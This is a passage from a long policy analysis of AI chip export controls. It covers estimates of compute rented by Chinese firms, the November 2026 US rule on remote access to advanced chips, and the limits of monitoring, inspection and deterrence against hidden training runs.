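| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers, which Epoch AI groups as "Other" | about 9 million |

The result is an upper limit on the chips that anyone in the world could rent, so Chinese companies could have reached it only if no bank, university or start-up elsewhere had rented any. The limit itself is uncertain because it is based on who owns the chips. Epoch AI warns against assuming that the cloud companies behind OpenAI and Anthropic rent all their capacity to those two, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide the rest between other customers and their own products.

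King considers the lower figure much more likely. It is based on press reports of particular rentals, so it omits unreported deals. ChinaTalk, which King cites, used a simulation to estimate about 1 million H100e. Renting would add over 60 per cent to the compute China has by other means if the rented amount is 670,000 H100e, and at least 80 per cent if it is 1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling was 660,000, so renting probably gives Chinese companies at least as much compute as smuggling does.

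A second analyst at ChinaTalk came at the question from the other end, by asking how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve the models they offer. The answer was about 2.8 million H100e, almost the same as the newsletter's count of chips, and the two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand. The second one admits to more guesswork and allows that both could be wrong by amounts that happen to match. In principle the demand figure yields an estimate of renting:

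rented compute = total demand − lawful and domestic chips − smuggled chips

Subtracting 1.2 million lawful and domestic H100 equivalents and the median estimate for smuggled chips leaves a remainder of about 940,000. The remainder is 1.3 million with Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling and zero with its high estimate. The method can't separate rented chips from smuggled ones, and its inputs come from different dates.

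Cloud providers could answer much of this question from their billing records. King writes that if they track the total, they do not publish it or, as far as King knows, share it with the US government.

### The rule of November 2026

The US government responded with a regulation called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which BIS (2026) released on 15 November to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law-firm briefing, takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The regulation is an interim final rule, which binds companies before the public has commented. It took effect on 19 November, and comments are open until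 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The main provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the sender knows that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. BIS picks them out by the same headquarters test as in 2023, applied here to Macau and 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out what the threshold means in hardware:

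12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 758 H100s

Ninety-five servers with eight chips each are enough to reach the limit, as are four GB300 racks of the type that reporters traced to Shanghai. The limit is less than half of what the rescinded Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year without a licence.

For frontier training, 758 H100s are very few. At 40 per cent of peak performance, they would take more than ten years to complete the hypothetical run. In one year they could perform just under 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore allows academic work and small products, but a Chinese company that wants to train a large model in a foreign data centre will exceed it many times over. Tencent's Japanese contract is about 45 times the threshold.

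A company could evade a limit on each data centre by using many of them, so BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and resources as a single pool, whether over a dedicated cable or only a digital connection. This restricts training more effectively than inference, because training needs closely connected chips. A company that only wants to run a finished model could rent 750 H100s in each of forty unconnected data centres, for a total of 30,000. BIS also counts all of a data centre's restricted customers together, so ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 80 H100s each would put the data centre over the limit.

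A customer's address reveals little about who owns it, and the rule requires data centres to check for direct or indirect ownership or control from the restricted countries. According to The National Law Review, BIS wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule through spin-offs and restructurings. The rule also covers customers that act on someone else's behalf. If a Singaporean firm with no Chinese owner rents chips from a data centre to train a model for a Chinese company, the data centre is providing compute "for" that company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To detect this, the data centre would have to know who the model is for.

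The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre with no Chinese customers later takes on a large one, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips inside the country. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers on a "significant" scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS does not define "significant", but A&O Shearman writes in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) that it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

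The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American-owned recipients are exempt from this requirement. According to the National Law Review, BIS judges applications by the country's own export controls and how well its government cooperates on enforcement, and it can add countries to the list.

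The two licence requirements overlap. Suppose, for example, that a data centre has 20,000 H100s and is ordering more.

| Data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Licence because of the destination? | Licence because of the rental? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | None | Yes | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | None | No, if the exporter reports | No |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | 5,000 | No, if the exporter reports | Yes |
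| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 5,000 | No | Yes |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | 500 | No | No |
| Any owner, in Texas | 5,000 | No | No |

The Texas case shows the largest gap. A chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover compute rented from American sites. TweakTown's *Loophole* relays an older report from The Information that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. A Chinese company may now find it easier to rent a large cluster in Texas than in Johor. The US government can search a building in Texas and order its owner to cut off a customer, so the gap is not necessarily a mistake, but the government first has to know that the customer is there.

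In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have helped identify who trains AI models on rented chips. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to check their customers and report to the government (Rapa and Evans, 2024, *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*). The rule was meant to stop foreigners from using American cloud services for cyberattacks, but it also had provisions on customers who train large AI models. The AGORA database of AI laws, which reproduces the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, lists it as a proposal that never became final.

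### When a data centre won't answer

A chip seller usually has no contract with the people who rent chips from the data centre it supplies. Under the November rule, to show that it did not know of a forbidden use, the seller must still obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, which establish who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. It must also be able to pass that information on to BIS.

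A&O Shearman calls a data centre's refusal to answer the seller's questions a red flag that the seller has to resolve before going ahead, while WilmerHale and Holland & Knight write that the seller is then presumed to know about a forbidden use. The rule supports both descriptions. As The National Law Review quotes it, a refusal or inability to answer is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", unless the seller can resolve it first. The seller can rebut this presumption but has to find the evidence. A seller that can't find any must apply for a licence or drop the sale.

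This goes further than BIS's general advice to exporters in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, which tells them to begin by deciding whether a transaction has any red flags. Under the new rule, the seller no longer makes that decision when a data centre doesn't disclose its tenants. Without the presumption, a seller would need a licence only if it knew who the tenants were, so it could hope to benefit from not finding out.

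BIS can thus stop a sale without knowing who the world's cloud customers are, because the lack of that information is itself the reason to stop it. It had already reversed the burden of proof in this way for foundries. BIS decides on licence applications case by case, so this is not quite a ban, but an official with no information about the tenants would have little reason to approve an application.

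This is further evidence against the action reading, and it has the drawback we would expect under the selection reading. The presumption applies to data centres that are "unable" to answer as well as to those that refuse. An operator with no Chinese tenants could therefore lose its next delivery because its contracts or local privacy law forbid it to name its customers.

A data centre that wants to hide a customer does better to supply a complete, plausible and false customer list than to withhold one, because the false list arouses no suspicion. Neither does the list of an honest data centre that has been fooled by a shell company. The pressure to disclose also depends on future orders. An operator that is expanding has a good reason to show Nvidia its customer records, while one that has all the chips it wants may prefer to keep a profitable customer and accept the risk.

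### Doubts about authority and reach

BIS used to say that a company providing computing capacity was outside the export rules because it sent the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over foreign adversaries' access to chips through the cloud, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts whether existing law allows every part of the rule.

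BIS answers that it is regulating hardware. The chips remain under American export rules after they leave the country, and BIS has long restricted what foreign owners may use such goods for. This argument is more convincing for a new shipment than for a data centre that has had its chips for two years and signs a new tenant, because no chips are shipped in the second case. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition existing data centres would violate if they failed to get the required licences within 90 days.

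Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" headquartered in China. In its boldest claim, BIS now says that this requirement always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that BIS had already reminded exporters in May 2026 that they still needed licences for exports to companies based in China, but the dispute is over whether a rental counts as such an export.

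The 50 per cent test would also have been a weak limit. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese company could have rented 49,000 of them, about 65 times the new threshold, without becoming the main user.

A BIS officer can't simply demand the tenants' contracts from a data centre in Malaysia, so enforcement abroad depends mostly on what Washington can withhold. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or by putting companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist.

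Malaysia may collect some of the missing information itself. According to The Vanguard USA, its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. A busy site with 10,000 H100s should draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling. If it reported importing that many but used only 5 megawatts, many of the chips would be idle, uninstalled or missing. Comparing the two figures would have been useful at Megaspeed. But regulators could not tell from them who was renting the chips.

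### What a landlord can see of a job

A full list of tenants still wouldn't show what they run, and at least one exemption in the November rule depends on knowing that. The rule exempts data centres that provide Chinese companies with compute solely for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for online shops and social networks, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The systems must do nothing else and must not generate text, images, audio, video or software. But a company that rents 5,000 chips to rank videos could use the same chips at night to train a language model. BIS relies on the exporter's report, which in turn relies on what the data centre says about its customer.

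Bills are the simplest independent evidence. They record chip-hours, which put an upper limit on how much computation a customer can have done:

H100-hours needed = operations ÷ (share of peak performance × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600)

A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, and would take 28 million even at 100 per cent, which no real system reaches. A customer who used fewer than 28 million hours therefore can't have completed such a run with 16-bit numbers. A bill for more hours proves much less, because the customer could have used them for inference or for thousands of small experiments. Bills can rule out a large run only if somebody adds them up across providers. A customer who spread 70 million hours evenly over three cloud companies would use about 23 million at each, and each company could truthfully say that no such run had taken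 place on its chips.

A cloud provider can learn more about the kind of job from its power use and network traffic. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results at the same moments, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, and most of the traffic stays inside the data centre. Inference demand varies with users' daily activity, and the answers go out to the internet. The provider can measure all this without reading a customer's data, which is roughly the kind of workload monitoring that Sastry and colleagues have in mind.

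The difference is becoming less clear, however. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and software adjusts it towards the successful ones, so the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they would for paying users. A customer could also hide training by running pointless calculations to smooth out its power use. Even if BIS correctly identified training, it would not know whether the model was going to recommend videos or write software. The low threshold makes detection harder, because 758 H100s draw only about one megawatt, a small part of the load at a large site.

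### Asking the developer

The European Union's AI Act requires reports from the developer, which knows what the chips are computing. A company must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations and puts it on the European market. The notice is due within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will be reached. The law presumes that such a model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

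The AI Act's threshold is a tenth of the hypothetical run, or about 3,250 H100s for ninety days. To apply it, the Commission needs to know who offers powerful models in Europe, which companies advertise, but not where the chips were or who owned them. The developer supplies the operation count, and if nobody has notified the Commission about a model, it can classify the model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The Act therefore addresses the fourth and hardest question about compute without requiring answers to the first three.

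The Act's duty to declare large models works because companies want European customers. A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia and sells it only in China has nothing to declare, however large the model is. The Act also exempts models used purely for military or national-security purposes, and it generally does not cover research until a product reaches the market, so a laboratory could use a powerful model internally for some time without declaring it. A developer that sells in Europe could also understate its operation count. To detect this, officials would need a whistleblower, the cloud provider's bills or a good estimate of how much compute a model of that quality should have taken. The duty therefore constrains large companies with a reputation and European revenue to lose more than it constrains a developer that hides its training run.

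The United States had a comparable duty for about a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

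The order called for reports from both the developer and the owner of the chips, so officials could in principle have compared them. But the reporting threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers, so the 32,500 chips of the hypothetical run would have fallen below the threshold either way. The developer would have had to report the run, but nobody would have had to report the cluster, so officials would have had only the developer's word for what it was training.

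## How enforcement weakens when visibility is partial

Every way of counting chips leaves some out, whether because of smuggling, private resale or a reporting threshold set too high. How much this weakens enforcement depends on what the authority wants to achieve. If inspectors overlook 1 per cent of the world's chips, a policy to slow a rival country's AI industry can still be mostly effective, while a ban on one dangerous training run may fail completely.

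### Slowing a country down

If a government wants a rival to have less compute, its loss from smuggling is roughly proportional to the number of chips that get in. Suppose again that China would have had 4 million H100e without the American ban, and has 1.2 million lawful and domestic H100e with it. Every 100,000 H100e that smugglers bring in would then undo about 3.6 per cent of the intended reduction. An authority that could stop every chip it saw, and no others, would keep 90 per cent of the effect with 90 per cent coverage.

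The loss is less even when measured in time. If China's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as Epoch AI finds that worldwide sales of AI compute are growing, then

delay in years = ln(compute without the ban ÷ compute with the ban) ÷ ln(2.5)

Without smuggling, the ban would put China about 16 months behind. With Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents, the delay would shrink to 10 months. Another 660,000 would shorten it by only four more months, because they would be a smaller proportional addition to China's larger stock.

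Analysts disagree about whether total compute is the right thing to measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the United States 77 per cent of total compute capacity and China 12 per cent, and argues that the shortage limits China's ability to sell AI services abroad. This effect is proportional, since a company with half the chips can serve roughly half the customers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China already had enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, although it expected a single frontier model to require millions by 2030. If CSIS is right, a ban could keep out most of the chips it targeted and still fail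 to achieve its goal.

### Preventing one training run

A rule against a particular training run has a threshold. It holds as long as nobody has enough hidden chips for the run, and one more shipment can break it. In the worst case, where one violator controls every chip that inspectors have missed,

runs that can be hidden at once = (1 − coverage) × world stock ÷ chips per run

The hypothetical run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,500 H100s for ninety days, or 0.16 per cent of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025. If inspectors covered 99 per cent of that stock, they would miss 200,000 H100e, enough for six such runs. By mid-2026 the stock had grown to about 33 million, and the uninspected 1 per cent would have been enough for ten. The stock has grown since then, and Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs alone came to 2 million H100e in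 the third quarter of 2026.

The result depends heavily on where a government sets the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only four include a limit above which training would be forbidden outright, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table applies the same assumptions to each size of run, including that the hardware runs at 40 per cent of peak performance.

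| Size of run (operations) | H100s needed for 90 days | Coverage needed to rule it out, mid-2026 | Runs hidden in a missing 1%, end of 2025 | Runs hidden in a missing 1%, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | 99.999% | 615 | 1,015 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 99.99% | 61 | 101 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 99.9% | 6 | 10 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 162,500 | 99.5% | 1 | 2 |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 99% | 0 | 1 |

A violator can also use fewer chips by training for longer. A developer that spread the run of 10^26 operations over a year could do it with about 8,000 H100s.

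Actual coverage is far below these levels. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. It is also easier to identify a chip's owner than the building that houses it. Epoch AI's data centre catalogue, which covers only the biggest and most visible sites, gives the location of 15 per cent of the chips.

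A million chips would be enough for thirty hypothetical runs if one organisation had them all. If a thousand owners had a thousand each, any one of them would need at least eight years to finish a single run alone. To judge the danger, an authority therefore has to know how concentrated the missing chips are, which is harder to learn than how many are missing.

Growth in the chip stock affects the two goals differently. Suppose that 5 per cent of the mid-2026 stock is hidden and that governments track every chip made afterwards. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the hidden share falls to 1.9 per cent after one year and 0.7 per cent after two. For a government that cares about relative strength, the problem mostly goes away. But the 1.65 million hidden H100e can still do the forbidden run until they wear out.

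### What it takes to hide a cluster

A violator also needs somewhere to put the chips. The hypothetical cluster would draw 45 megawatts including cooling, about a seventh as much as xAI's Colossus in March 2025. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts and $7 billion worth of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), so the smaller cluster's hardware would cost about $1 billion if cost scales with power. A state or a large company could easily afford that, but would find it harder to keep the building secret.

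Koopmanschap and Barten put the practical limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which they equate to 10,000 H100e. Analysts can identify a site mainly by its cooling equipment. Large data centres reject heat through cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside such a small building gives an analyst good reason to look closer.

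An operator with 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100e fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for a determined agency to check. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, and many other businesses draw as much power.

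The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study, in which a computer program classified buildings in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest drawing 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to fix a limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide. They write that if a state actively conceals its chips, even a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

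The limit also shifts as hardware improves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that computing performance per watt rose 1.34-fold a year. If that continued, the number of H100e a 10-megawatt site could hold would rise from 10,000 to about 32,000 in four years, nearly enough for the hypothetical run.

People are the other weakness of a secret site. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows about it has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of telling an outsider. Then

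chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.995^(number of people)

With 200 people the chance is 63 per cent a year, and with 1,000 it is over 99 per cent. The formula assumes that people decide independently. A military programme that vets and isolates its staff would lower the chance, but it would still need electricians, chip technicians and researchers, some of whom would have to leave visible jobs.

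### Training across several sites

A violator could try to get below the satellite limit by splitting the run between small sites. In ordinary large-scale training, the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site work alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) reports that a newer version cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar quality. Prime Intellect has trained a 10-billion-parameter model using an open version of DiLoCo. That is small for a frontier model, so these results don't establish that the method would work as well for a run of 10^26 operations.

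Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, because small sites could escape detection by satellite. If a ban forced violators to train covertly, they argue, several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small data centres. Seven such sites would be enough for the hypothetical run, and each would draw about 7 megawatts, including cooling.

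Seven sites also mean seven power contracts and seven groups of staff. If each site has a 10 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the chance that investigators find at least one is

1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 52 per cent

A violator gains by splitting a large training run across several smaller sites if investigators are less likely to find any of them than to find one large site. Finding one of the smaller sites might also do the violator less damage, because investigators who find 5,000 chips in a warehouse have not yet found a large training run. Distributed training therefore makes evasion easier, but how much easier depends on detection rates that nobody has published.

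### A model of a covert project

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that includes an estimate of how much compute a government could hide. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan as a call to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under its central agreement, the United States and China would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that each side can inspect.

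In the model, China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate that China could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. The median is 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance that the United States finds the project later. That amount would be 1.4 per cent or less of the world's AI compute only if the total were at least 107 million H100e, over three times the mid-2026 stock, so the estimate describes a later and much larger industry.

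A hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would be enough for 46 of the hypothetical runs at once, so an agreement meant only to prevent them would have failed. The AI Futures Project is less worried because it judges a hidden project by whether it could overtake everyone else. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author helped write the scenario, the group thinks it could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It calculates that a project with the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The visible projects would have about 66 times as much compute, and both governments would aim to finish the most important safety work within that decade.

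This reassurance depends on compute continuing to matter as much as it does now. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that no agreement of this kind can work once someone can train a dangerous model on a university department's hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a method that efficient, and wants restrictions on what they may share. A reply points out that the plan already includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

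Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, write that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. That may well be true, but it assumes that both governments cooperate and search their own territory. Outsiders using public sources have located only the 15 per cent in Epoch AI's catalogue.

### Making evasion unprofitable

An authority that can't see every breach may still deter most of them. A smuggler who is in it for the money compares the expected profit with the expected penalty. Let m be the profit and k the penalty, both as multiples of the value of the goods, and let p be the chance of being caught and made to pay. The smuggler breaks even when

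(1 − p) × m = p × k

and solving for p gives

p = m ÷ (k + m)

If smugglers make a profit of half the goods' value and the penalty equals the full value, the authority has to catch a third of them to cancel the expected profit from smuggling. If the penalty is four times the value, catching 11 per cent is enough.

| Profit, as a multiple of the goods' value | Break-even chance, penalty 1× | Penalty 2× | Penalty 4× |
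|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |

David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, suggested a penalty of this size to Congress in February 2026. After a congressman argued that current fines might not deter misconduct, Peters agreed that higher penalties were "really key" and said they could begin at four times the value of the unlawful transaction, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. He also warned against discouraging companies from reporting their own violations. Epoch AI's median assumption is that a quarter of all diversion becomes known. Under the formula, if every known case led to the full penalty, a smuggler with a 50 per cent profit would lose money on average at four times the value but still come out ahead at one times. At the bottom of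 Epoch AI's range, where only a tenth becomes known, the smuggler would still come out slightly ahead even at four times the value.

However, not all known cases end in a penalty. If half of them did, the chance of paying would be 12.5 per cent, barely above break-even. The size of the fine also matters only if someone can pay it. Hao Global, the Houston company that moved $160 million of hardware, had almost no assets. If a front company can pay only a tenth of the value of the goods, k is 0.1 whatever fine the law allows, and the break-even chance rises to 83 per cent. Prison sentences help only against people within reach of an American court.

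Large companies are easier to deter because they have assets and want to stay in business. Peters' two main examples were settlements of $95 million with Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, and $252 million with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. He said BIS collected roughly $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal year 2025. A fourfold penalty on the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case would be $10 billion, about 36 times that total.

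The formula fits traders better than governments. A state that wants chips for a weapons programme may value them at many times their price. If its net gain from the chips would be five times their price, a penalty of four times the price deters it only when the chance of being caught exceeds 56 per cent. A state can also often refuse to pay the penalty.

### Checking the chips on the register

When owners have declared their chips, inspectors can check a small sample and still have a good chance of finding a large violation. If a share b of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and each inspection would reveal it, then

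chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − b)^(number of chips checked)

If 1 per cent of an owner's chips are in breach, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The chance is about the same whether the owner has 100,000 chips or ten million, as long as the share in breach is the same.

An official learns little from inspecting a chip unless the chip has kept some record of its work. Shavit (2023) designed a system for keeping such a record in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* At random times, software built into each chip would save a snapshot of part of the model in the chip's memory, and a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot. The developer would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. They would then compare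 the fingerprints with the transcript, partly by repeating some of the training. A developer who invented a harmless transcript would have to make it produce the same snapshot, which Shavit thinks is probably very difficult. The details of the model could stay secret, since much of the comparison would use fingerprints.

Shavit's formula for the number of checks accounts for the possibility that a chip saved no snapshot during the month before an inspection.

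s = [ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − b × g)] × (M ÷ T)

Here s is the number of chips to check in each monitoring period of M days, P is the desired probability of catching the run, T is the run's length in days, and g is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one snapshot during the period. If a chip saves one snapshot every ten days on average and the period is thirty days, g is 95 per cent. The last factor reduces the number of checks per period for long runs, because inspectors get several chances to catch them. Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a breach.

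Inspectors must check far more chips to catch small training runs. At an owner with 100,000 H100s, they would need to check about 60 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of finding a year-long run of about 10^26 operations. For a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they would need to check 24,300. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so that each owner's share looked small. Inspectors would then have to treat all the world's chips as if they belonged to one owner.

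For that case, Shavit calculated that finding a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for a total of 30 million H100e, close to the 33 million sold by mid-2026. Using the sales figure raises the requirement to about 255 inspectors. If the stock grew another 2.6-fold in a year, the same limit would require about 660 inspectors, while a limit ten times higher would require a tenth as many.

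None of these checks can select a chip that is missing from the register. Shavit is explicit about this, and makes the tracking of new chips one of the system's three parts. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them. Shavit treats the unmonitored chips as a lower limit on the size of run that the system can reliably detect. With today's numbers the limit is high. A million hidden chips could perform

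(1,000,000 ÷ 32,500) × 10^26 ≈ 3 × 10^27 operations

in ninety days. In the worst case, then, inspectors could check every declared chip on earth and still not rule out a run thirty times larger than the hypothetical one.

Good monitoring of declared sites gives violators another reason to use undeclared ones. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a power meter can detect training disguised as inference, and that the most effective disguise needed 93 per cent more compute. Someone with hidden chips avoids the meter and doesn't need the extra compute. Shavit's system would also have to leave some known chips unmonitored at first, because inspectors can't yet reliably tell model training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

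### Who stays off the register

The worst-case calculations assume that all the missing chips belong to a violator, and random sampling assumes that violations are spread evenly. The truth is probably between the two, but closer to the worst case than a high coverage figure suggests, because violators have the most to gain from not registering.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations own large clusters and 50 of them intend to break the rules. Of the 950 honest owners, 99 per cent register, but only 40 per cent of the violators do. The register then covers about 960 owners, or 96 per cent of the total, but only 20 of the 50 violators. An official who inspected everyone on it would find a violation rate of about 2 per cent, although the true rate is 5 per cent.

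| | Honest owners | Violators | Share of violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register | 940.5 | 20 | 2% |
| Off the register | 9.5 | 30 | 76% |

More inspections of registered owners would raise costs for the 940 honest ones and could catch at most 20 violators. The November 2026 rule on rented chips has a similar weakness, since a data centre that keeps honest records of its customers gives BIS more to question than one that invents them. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that BIS already requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain but that gaps in enforcement remain. It recommends stronger and more consistent checks on intermediaries, the companies most able to hide where chips went.

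The register is still useful for finding the other 30. When nearly all honest owners have registered, an unregistered cluster is suspicious in itself. In this example, three out of four unregistered clusters belong to violators, so officials can decide to visit one without knowing what it is running. For this to work, registration has to be easy enough that honest owners rarely skip it, and inspectors have to be available.

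### Eleven officers

At the same hearing in February 2026, Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had "only 11 export control officers conducting end-use checks overseas". Even at Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector per year, eleven officers could check only 11,000 chips a year. That is less than half of the roughly 25,000 checks needed to find a run of 10^26 operations anywhere in the world, and the officers also have duties beyond AI chips. According to Peters, BIS had about $191 million in funding. He told Congress that more money would pay for more agents, analysts and overseas officers.

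Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the moment of detection and leave the response to others. But a smuggler pays only if someone acts on what the authority can see. In simplified form,

chance of punishment = share of shipments visible × share of those checked × share of checks that lead to a penalty

In a hypothetical case, BIS sees 90 per cent of shipments, checks 20 per cent of those and secures a penalty for 60 per cent of the violations it checks. A smuggler's chance of punishment is then 10.8 per cent, just below the break-even point for a 50 per cent profit and a fourfold penalty. If BIS raised its coverage to 99 per cent, the chance would rise to 11.9 per cent. If it doubled the number of checks instead, the chance would rise to 21.6 per cent. When an agency already has more leads than it can follow up, additional staff help it more than additional records. Additional records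 would help more if the agency saw only a tenth of shipments, because its officers would have little to check.

Delays also weaken enforcement. Lawmakers asked Peters whether China was delaying American requests to inspect buyers there. He said he had not yet seen evidence that China blocked requests for extended periods, but agreed that waiting a year would be unreasonable. In a year, a developer could finish four of the hypothetical ninety-day runs and move the chips before the inspector arrived.

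## Tools that add visibility, and chip-level rules that need less of it

An official who can check a chip's location over a network doesn't have to wait for permission to visit the building where it's kept. Nvidia already has software for such checks, and in early December 2026 Congress was close to requiring some form of location check on advanced chips sold abroad. Registers, inspections and informants can reveal some of what a network check misses. Other proposals would build limits into the chips, so officials would need to know less.

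### Timing a signal

Location verification is a technical check that a chip is in the country or at the site where it is supposed to be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the think tank IAPS, identifies methods based on signal delay as the most promising. These methods work in four steps.

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. Nobody can predict the number, so the owner can't prepare a reply in advance.
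2. The chip signs the number with a secret digital key that it has carried since manufacture.
3. The server checks that the signature belongs to that chip and notes how long the reply took.
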